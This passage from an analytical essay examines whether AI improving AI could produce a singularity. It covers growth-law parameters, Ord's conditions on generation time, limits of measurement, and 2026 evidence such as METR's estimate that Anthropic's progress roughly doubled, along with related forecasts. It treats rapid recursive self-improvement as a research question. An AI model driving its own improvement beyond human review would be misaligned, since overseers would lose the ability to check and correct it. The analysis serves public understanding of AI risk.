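Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. The doublings then last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, then just over 1 month, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. At the threshold between them, each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, but the same amount of time, because the workforce has also doubled. In the slow case r is about 0.6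 and p about 0.4, and in the fast case r is about 1.7 and p about 1.4.

It is easy to confuse r with p because they pass 1 together and both are written as r in the literature. Eth and Davidson, like Epoch AI, use r for λ/β. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the growth law as kA^r, so Ord's r is the exponent p. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the returns to research are 2 but the growth exponent is 1.25. If A initially grows at 50% a year, it becomes infinite after eight years, but a reader who took 2 to be the exponent would expect this after two years.

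### What the derivation leaves out

Setting L equal to C × A treats AI research as pure thinking and leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives thinking a weight α and experiments the remaining weight, which replaces λ with λα in the formulas for p and r. (Forethought uses the letter p for λα, which is different from the p used here.) Its middle assumptions are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, although Forethought knows of no good evidence for the value of λ. With these values, correcting for experiments lowers the growth exponent from 1.35 to 1.05. If growth starts at 50% a year, it then becomes infinite after 40 years instead of about 6.

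The derivation also treats λ as a constant, so doubling the number of researchers from one billion to two billion helps as much, in proportion, as doubling it from ten to twenty. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible because people can divide research into only so many useful tasks. Its author still thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion. If extra researchers eventually contributed nothing, λ would fall to zero and p to 1 − β.

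Another problem is that A in this model counts researchers without measuring how good they are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If they would not, the model overstates what adding researchers can do. Ord, who calls the process a "labour explosion", suggests that the model may also understate what would happen, since AI systems could make themselves more intelligent whenever that helped more than adding copies. The equations do not show which error is larger.

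### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the law kA^p, every p above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. Anyone who relies on it will therefore conclude that growth faster than exponential must be singular. Ord shows that this conclusion depends on the choice of formula. Consider a different law:

dA/dt = A × log A

If A starts at 2, it is about 170 after two years, a million after three and 27 million billion after four. A eventually overtakes every exponential curve, so its growth is **super-exponential**, but it remains finite at every date.

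Ord's general test adds up the time A takes to grow to infinity. Each small increase in A takes a time equal to the size of the increase divided by A's growth rate at that point. Growth is **singular** if these times add up to a finite total; otherwise, A never reaches infinity. The total is infinite for a growth rate of A log A but finite for A (log A)², so a small difference in the growth rate can determine whether growth is singular.

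Ord suggests that AI research could follow A log A if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total, perhaps because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. Kurzweil proposed the same formula in 2003 and liked it partly because it avoided the infinity. He wrote that in a finite world "it is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge." Kurzweil did more than any other writer to popularise the singularity, but he did not expect a mathematical one. Ord concedes that only a narrow range of formulas behaves like this, and that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push growth outside that range.

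### Generation time

The range becomes much wider once the model reflects how AI systems improve. Differential equations describe continuous change, such as a cup of tea cooling, but AI improves in steps, because someone has to design, train, test and deploy each successor before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the **generation time**, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

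If every generation takes six months, there are only twenty generations in ten years. A starts out finite and each generation adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite in that time, no matter how steeply the gains rise. A singularity is therefore impossible, but growth can still be enormous. If A starts at 1 and each generation adds A² to it, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then more than 10 trillion within three years.

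Growth can be singular only if the generations get shorter. Ord's example comes from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would occur within four years.

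By the same arithmetic, the 21st doubling takes one minute. In that minute, the machines would have to invent a better chip, build the equipment to make it and manufacture enough chips to replace the old ones. If instead no doubling can take less than three months, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start by the end of year four, when their speed would have become infinite without the limit. After that, their speed multiplies by 16 every year, which is only exponential growth.

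In his own, more elaborate equations, Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing would halve every four years while people did the research and fall faster as artificial computer scientists joined them. He also assumed that society would spend a fixed sum on such machines each year. Depending on the sum, the equations reached infinity after a little under 5 years, about 11 years or a little over 21. He did not take this literally, writing that such infinities usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". For the 11-year case, he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold.

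Ord's theorem states what a singularity requires when growth comes in steps. There are two conditions:

- **The Zeno condition:** the generation times add up to a finite total.
- **The boundlessness condition:** the gains add up to infinity.

If the Zeno condition fails, only finitely many generations fit before any given date. If the boundlessness condition fails, A stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Generation times of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on fail the Zeno condition because their sum grows without limit, though very slowly. A slightly faster decline, in which the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, meets it.

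These conditions also apply to the shrinking gains that caused trouble for Chalmers. Gains that halve each time fail the boundlessness condition, but gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on pass it. If each generation took half as long as the last, machines would complete infinitely many generations in a finite time. Steady gains of 10%, which Chalmers's proportionality thesis would deliver, produce only exponential growth if the generation time stays constant.

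Ord concludes that a singularity depends more on shortening the loop than on increasing the gain from each iteration. He is right about singularities in the strict sense, but the gains still matter for how far AI could get in three years, as the jump from 1 to 10 trillion shows.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a related limit using a different model, in which an improvement helps further research only after a delay. More staff and computers can speed up the feedback only to a certain point. For example, if a development cycle lasts six months and multiplies a small gain by 1.5, feedback cannot increase the gain more than 2.25-fold a year, whatever the budget.

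It therefore matters whether the loop can keep shortening. Eth and Davidson expect AI systems to find ways to shorten training runs. Forethought tested the idea by assuming that some of each software improvement goes into faster training instead of better AI, and its forecasts barely changed. Ord expects generation time to reach a floor. Some loops, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools around it, take only seconds but improve only a small part of the system. Training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips can take decades. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on recursive self-improvement, adds that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation shorter.

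These views are compatible because they answer different questions. Any floor on training time rules out singular growth, and it is hard to believe that there is none. Forethought asks whether several years of progress could fit into one, which requires training to get only several times faster.

### Why early data cannot settle the question

Suppose a laboratory reports that its AI systems improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, growth is super-exponential, but capability remains finite at every date. A curve that reaches infinity could also be fitted to these three figures, so they are not enough to predict a singularity or its date.

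No record of this kind can confirm or rule out a singularity, because Ord's conditions depend on the whole curve out to infinity and a record covers only a finite part of it. Growth that is slow now could become much steeper later, or the reverse. Ord treats a measured p above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion and a p below 1 as limited evidence against one. He would also look at how p is changing and how far generation time can fall, and he suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

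No finite record can settle what happens at infinity, but Ord's result also matters in practice because p may change soon. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up some parts of AI development and not others. If training a model involves two processes and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the cost soon depends almost entirely on the other. A process that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can improve only twofold. In either case, p could fall from above 1 to below 1 from one year to the next.

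For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that speeds up without extra people or computing power, which means p > 1 in the simple growth law. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, a much stricter meaning than Good's.

The speed of progress is also a poor guide to whether feedback is amplifying itself. Burtsev shows that a large research budget can produce fast progress even as feedback dies away, and that self-amplifying feedback can at first be too slow for anyone to notice.

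### How the choice of measure matters

Chalmers admitted that his argument might work on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. Growth laws also depend on the scale. If A, a measure of machine intelligence, grows exponentially, then the logarithm of A grows linearly, although both describe the same machines.

A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses computer chess as evidence against the intelligence explosion. Ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. The post calls the Elo rating the natural measure of chess skill, but Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds against a fixed opponent.

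So whether growth is super-exponential can depend on the scale, but whether it is singular depends on the scale much less. On the p = 1.1 curve, A is about 10 trillion after 19 years and its natural logarithm is only 30, yet both become infinite in year 20. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If two measures are similar, either both have a singularity at the same time or neither has one.

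Switching between dissimilar measures of the same progress can create a singularity or remove one. Suppose an AI system's success rate on one kind of task rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, and reaches 100% on a certain date. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 and becomes infinite on that date, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on that kind of task.

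Ord warns that a popular measure of AI progress behaves somewhat like this. The research organisation METR estimates a "time horizon" for each AI model, based on how long people need for the tasks the model can complete. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests. It could still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas, and another system might solve far harder problems with less computing power.

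Software efficiency, the A of the derivation, has a similar weakness. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a program can check. Ord notes that performance might level off where no program can check the answer, even with unlimited computing power. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. In their model, the narrow abilities can accelerate without the broad ones doing so.

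### From acceleration to saturation

Ord sketches what an explosion might look like if generation time has a floor and A has a ceiling:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth at roughly the familiar pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls. The percentage growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time nears its floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
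4. A approaches its ceiling and growth slows down, which is **saturation**.

The sketch assumes that each generation improves on the last by a constant factor, and the phases would look different if that factor varied. To include a ceiling, the sketch also needs a term that holds growth back more and more as A rises, because the growth law kA^p alone keeps A rising without limit for any p ≥ 0.

Where growth would stop matters more than whether it has a limit. Ord lists several limits that could stop an intelligence explosion before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself, which people often assume are the only barrier. They include the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, the available training data and the energy of a single star. Some of these limits could move. In Burtsev's model, stalled growth can take off again after a scientific advance makes further improvement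 possible.

Forethought guesses that, once AI can fully automate AI research, software could still become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient at training. Growth could closely follow a hyperbola for most of that range and flatten only near the top. The model's prediction of infinite growth would then be false, but the model would still have been useful for describing almost all of the growth that occurred.

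### What the word "singularity" adds

In these models, a singularity is a date at which a calculated quantity becomes infinite. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way when it reports a simulation that "generates a singularity within six years". A reader unfamiliar with the model could easily take this as a forecast that human history will end abruptly in the early 2030s.

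The equations do not support that reading. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite, and says that some real limit will constrain growth before the date arrives. At that point the equations stop describing AI, but nothing special needs to happen to AI. In Solomonoff's example with a three-month floor, the end of year four is like any other time that year.

Singular growth does not involve an abrupt break either. On the p = 1.1 curve, every doubling is about 7% shorter than the one before, and there is no point at which ordinary growth ends and another kind begins. The model also lacks the unpredictability that Vinge associated with the word "singularity", because its equation gives the value of A at every moment up to a certain date. The variable A measures the efficiency of software or the amount of research labour, so an argument that human life will change beyond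 recognition needs further premises about what that research achieves.

A feature of an argument is rhetorical if removing it should not lower confidence in the conclusion. The infinity is rhetorical for the claim that AI progress could become extremely fast, because learning that A will stay finite should not make anyone doubt that claim. The size of λ compared with β is substantive, and so is how far generation time can fall. Critics who answer that nothing grows forever have refuted only the infinity. Ord points out that if AI merely made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

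## What measurements say about AI improving AI

In the simple growth models, research done by AI keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of computers only if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Economists measured returns of this kind in other industries long before AI could do any research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues compared how fast various technologies improved with how much research went into them. They found that steady improvement generally took more and more researchers. They also found the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research that Thorstad uses against the singularity hypothesis.

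The chip figures nevertheless imply a high value of r. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors, so r was about 5. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without making productivity grow any faster, which puts r at roughly a third. Ideas became harder to find in both cases, but only in the wider economy did this happen fast enough to stop a loop from sustaining itself.

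Eth and Davidson tried to estimate r for AI itself by comparing how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of human researchers had grown. Software efficiency had probably grown faster than the workforce, so they put r above 1. They concluded that once AI could do all of AI research, it might produce dramatically better systems within months, even on the same computers.

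These estimates measure research effort by headcount, which is their weak point, because researchers also had more computing power every year. Suppose software efficiency doubled 1.8 times a year, close to the lower estimate of algorithmic progress given earlier, while the number of researchers doubled once a year. Then r appears to be 1.8. But if computing power for experiments doubled twice a year and mattered as much as labour, total research input doubled 1.5 times a year, and the return on all inputs was only 1.2. In an explosion driven by software alone, computing power stays fixed, so doubling the labour raises total input by only half a doubling, and r is half of 1.2, or 0.6.

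The growth rates of staff and computing power in this example are invented, but they show how an estimate can cross the threshold even when the software data stay the same. Forethought's middle assumptions, which do account for experiments, imply an r of 1.2. Lowering λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, from Forethought's poorly supported 0.6 to 0.4 would reduce r to 0.8.

### When computing power is scarce

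These calculations assume that extra thinking can partly make up for a shortage of experiments. If it cannot, adding researchers soon stops helping. In economics, the *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how much research speeds up when labour multiplies and computing power stays the same, assuming the two count equally and no effort is duplicated.

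| Research labour | Elasticity 2 (easy to replace) | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 (hard to replace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 30 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| 1,000 times | 266 times | 32 times | 1.998 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a billion times as many researchers would not quite double the speed. Forethought's model uses an elasticity of 1.

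Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing power could replace each other fairly easily. In a second model, which accounted for how large the leading AI models had become, they could not. The results differ because the two models define an experiment differently. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have reduced the computing power an experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from small models, but much less if they have to test an idea at the size of the latest models before they can trust it, because that size keeps growing.

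### How much of the work AI does

By 2026, researchers also had data from a period when AI did some of the work. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, describes a University of Cambridge paper that cites two trends at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

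Neither AI's share of the code nor the amount of code merged measures how much AI progress has accelerated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If AI wrote 80% of that code, people wrote the other 20%, or 1.6 times an engineer's daily output in 2024. AI could therefore reach an 80% share without people writing any less code than before. More code also doesn't mean proportionately more progress. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it counts lines regardless of their quality.

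*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the index behind the 26% figure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026 and sorted them into a tree of categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded it on Epoch AI's scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The second-highest grade, which Anthropic calls "leads", went to 26% of the work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). At that grade, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

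If every task took the same amount of time and AI now did 26% of them instantly, the kind of bottleneck Thorstad describes would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 1.35. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the other tasks, or smaller, if many of the tasks it leads are ones nobody would otherwise have done. The index also relies on Claude to assess Claude's work, although the rise from 1% is too large for a modest bias to explain.

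Staff estimates of their own productivity are a third kind of evidence. Employees using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model estimated their output at about four times what it would be without AI, according to 龙's article on the company's June figures, *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*. A month earlier, METR (2026) had warned in a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports that such surveys provide little evidence. It criticised the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

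METR had reason to distrust self-reports because of an experiment it ran in 2025. For each task, it randomly allowed or forbade experienced programmers to use AI. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The slowdown is out of date because today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

### A doubling of the pace at Anthropic

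The best evidence on acceleration so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how it was done. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

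The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's own scores are the better guide.

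METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the explanation. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year.

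Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the report to imply that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders should give weight to METR's judgement, but they cannot check the 80% figure without seeing that evidence.

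Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stresses that METR's report appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and describes it as commissioned by the company. METR took no payment but did accept free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's interest in looking impressive is a reason to check its data carefully, but not a reason to dismiss a finding by outsiders who had seen internal records. Anthropic's own public statements had also been more cautious than METR's.

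*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling that is plausibly due to AI. METR's reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

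The threshold of two comes from a company policy and has no special significance for the singularity argument, so the difference between 1.97 and 2.03 matters little to that argument. The press also made the finding sound firmer than it was. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens with the doubling, but its summary doesn't mention that the finding applies to well-specified tasks.

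The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that there was just one jump, when Anthropic's Mythos appeared, and no lasting change of pace. Someone looking only at released models could still argue this.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

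Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress means AI is speeding up researchers far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to supply all the extra progress. Where software used to account for half to two-thirds of progress, it must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of AI's contribution is uncertain.
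2. Software progress itself depends on labour and experiments. If they matter equally, as in the middle column of the table above, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep the new pace going for months, the speed-up has to keep growing, and by now it may need to be about 10 times.

Cotra uses "10 times" to describe researchers who live through ten working days for every day that passes in the outside world. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would do less than ten times the work because they duplicate work and wait for one another.

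Anthropic staff have informally reported a twelvefold speed-up, which is close to this estimate. The agreement supports the estimate less than it seems to, because Cotra's figure depends on an assumed elasticity of 1 and the staff figure is the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. The first step is much more secure than the other two, and it helps rule out a low elasticity. If labour and experiments count equally and software is now improving 2.5 times as fast, the elasticity must be above 0.5, because at 0.5 no amount of labour could more than double the speed. Scarce computing power could still become a tighter limit later.

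The third step also supports the sceptics' case. If AI's speed-up of research levelled off at tenfold, progress would slowly decline as ideas became harder to find. The speed-up has to keep growing just to hold progress steady, and has to grow faster still to produce an explosion. According to Cotra's subtitle, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", but METR did not measure whether acceleration compounds.

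### Benchmarks and real work

METR's time horizons, which rate models by the length of the tasks they can complete, have become less useful as models have improved. To estimate one, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the tasks no longer showed where its abilities ended. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours, which is wide enough to fit either a steady trend or a sharp acceleration. The problem remains because newer models are even more capable.

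Critics have also had trouble interpreting benchmarks. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) cites as evidence of diminishing returns a fall in yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose about fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit, even if their underlying abilities are still growing quickly.

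Epoch AI has tried to avoid both problems by giving models its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that the organisation does regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to people. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

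In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reported on six models, including two newer ones. None met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the key findings. Those are serious weaknesses in a system meant to decide what AI research to do next. But Epoch's standard is high, and a model that falls short of it can still save a researcher a lot of time.

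The two newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fable averaged 17 points more on the real work. Since models with the same index score can differ this much in practice, METR's result needs careful interpretation. A doubling in the growth of a similar index could mean more or less than a doubling in the growth of research ability.

### Counting how many further gains each gain produces

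Burtsev proposes a number that would answer the question more directly. Epidemiologists ask how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev asks how much further improvement each improvement in AI produces, and defines a "recursive reproduction number":

R = χa/σ

*a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that remains after review, testing, training and everything else between an idea and a working successor. σ (sigma) is how much harder the same gain makes the next one. If a better model could raise research productivity by 10%, but only half of that benefit remains and further progress becomes 8% harder, then R is 5/8, or about 0.6, and the effect of the improvement fades over successive generations. If R is above 1, the effect grows. Burtsev calls the threshold at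 R = 1 **recursive criticality**.

If AI does all the research and nothing is lost on the way, R equals r. R is lower while people still do much of the work, so r could be 1.2 for fully automated research even if R is well below 1 today.

Crossing the threshold would not necessarily have a dramatic effect. By Burtsev's formula, the effect of a small extra improvement would take about 13 years to double if R were 1.2, the development cycle lasted six months, software improved 3.5-fold a year, and ideas got harder to find at Forethought's middle value. Progress would be fast in the meantime, but mostly for other reasons. An explosion within a few years would require R to be well above 1 or progress within each cycle to be much faster.

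Burtsev also shows that measuring one company may not be enough. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories produces 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at the other, through published research, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory's own loop sustains itself, but their combined loop does, with an R of 1.1. Anthropic gave this kind of transfer as its reason for redacting METR's evidence.

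### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The futurist Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That estimate puts Burtsev's R between 0.1 and 0.2, meaning that each gain produces another a tenth to a fifth as large. At that rate, all the further gains together would add only 11% to 25% to the original improvement.

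To support the estimate, Naam claims that companies have kept up the pace of AI research only by using exponentially more resources, and that they may already need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also claims that large gains on benchmarks lead to much smaller gains in real work. In September 2026, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

That last claim has held up least well. Six weeks later, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Naam had said that better data were needed and that he might be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have. The rest of his case does not depend on a constant pace, though, because progress can speed up even when the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

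A larger difficulty is that Naam's estimate may not apply to fully autonomous self-improvement, although he sets out to ask whether even that would run away. His figure of 5 to 10 comes from current data, and the current loop still depends largely on people. If the loop's strength rose in proportion to the share of work that AI leads, raising that share from 26% to 100% would multiply the strength by almost four, and R would be between 0.4 and 0.8. Naam would still be right, but by a much smaller margin. The proportional assumption could also be badly wrong. If the tasks that people still do limit the pace of progress, automating the last few could strengthen the loop more than automating all the others did.

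Smith published Naam's essay on his blog with an introduction that called the case cogent but dependent on many assumptions, and added that AI would soon be superhuman in most respects anyway. Looking back at the essay in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that discussion of AI safety should centre on whether an intelligence explosion will happen, but he does not dispute the estimate. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with sceptics that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. Gaining those abilities is one thing that would change R, and data on today's loop cannot show whether or when AI will gain them.

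### AI 2027 so far

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, makes unusually checkable predictions about AI improving AI. At a fictional leading company, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and twice as fast by the end of that year. The multiplier reaches 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and about 50 in September, and the company has superintelligence by the end of the year.

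*AI 2027* had a figure of about 2 for October 2026. The closest match is Cotra's estimate that software is improving 2 to 3 times as fast, so reality was on schedule or a little ahead. Mowshowitz puts it several months ahead. METR's figure of about 2 is not directly comparable, because it covers progress from software and computing power together.

The scenario scores less well on other measures. Naam argues that the real world looks nothing like the scenario, because AI does much worse on actual research than on benchmarks, and Epoch's tests support him on the gap between research and benchmarks. The score also depends on which companies are counted. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers together would put the scenario ahead of reality, but the scenario describes only the leading developer.

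Sceptics' claims need checking too. In November 2025, El Louadi dismissed *AI 2027*, arguing partly that the record contained "exactly zero instances" of what Good had described and no inflection point in the growth of AI's abilities. The claim about an inflection point no longer holds, at least for Anthropic, but the stricter claim that no system has ever kept improving itself without people is still true. Anthropic says it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, and its index recorded no work that AI did entirely alone.

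The successes of *AI 2027* support its later chapters less than one might expect. So far, it has mostly had to predict how quickly a company would put AI to work on research. From March 2027 onwards, its forecasts depend on what happens when AI does nearly all the research, and so on whether r is comfortably above 1. A loop with an r of 0.6 could have produced the same record for 2026, because progress speeds up as people hand over their work to AI, whatever the value of r. The value of r makes a visible difference only when little work is left to hand over.

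Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd that puts this point close to the end of 2027. Stan reports tentative extrapolations from the Cambridge paper in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Both extend recent trends, but a share of work cannot rise above 100%, so its growth must eventually slow, and it will slow early if the remaining tasks are the hardest.

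### Telling an explosion from fast, steady progress

The table lists several observations over the next few years that would favour one outcome over the other, provided that staff and computing power keep growing at their usual rates.

| What to measure | Fast but steady progress | Explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Rises as AI takes over work, then levels off | Keeps rising after AI has taken over nearly all the work |
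| How much AI speeds up researchers | Grows, but the pace of progress does not | Grows, and the pace grows with it |
| Effect of a better model on its successors | Shrinks with each generation | Grows with each generation |
| Extra computing power | Needed to keep up the pace | Speeds up a process that would accelerate anyway |
| Time between generations | Stays at several months | Falls repeatedly |

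The effect of a better model on its successors is the most informative of these and the hardest to measure. *What Improves, Who Drives It* stresses that a system can produce better and better agents without becoming any better at producing improvements. To test for this, a company could give the same research project, with the same staff and computing power, to teams using last year's model and this year's. It would then train a successor from each team's results, use both successors for another round of research, and see whether the gap between the two lines of models widened or narrowed. A widening gap would show that improvements were leading to further improvements. The experiment would be extremely expensive at full scale, but a company could run it with small models, though these might behave differently.

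Tracking only the pace of progress takes fewer resources but more time. METR's 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If the true figure rose from 1.9 to 2.5 next year, an equally imprecise measurement could easily miss the change. Progress would have to accelerate for several generations, or very sharply in one, before researchers could tell from benchmark scores whether the loop was strengthening or had given the company a single large boost.

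## Extrapolating history to a date

Data on AI improving AI cover only a few years, but another kind of singularity argument uses records of population, economic output or major inventions that go back thousands of years. Its supporters fit a curve to the record, find that it rises towards infinity, and calculate the date when it gets there. The argument appeals partly because it seems to need neither a theory of intelligence nor an estimate of r, the returns to research.

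In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a formula to human population size and calculated that the population would become infinite in 2026. The paper's full title gave the day as Friday 13 November, which passed recently. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. They wrote nothing about intelligent machines, but their paper is the best test so far of whether a long record of acceleration can predict a date.

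### The doomsday equation

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

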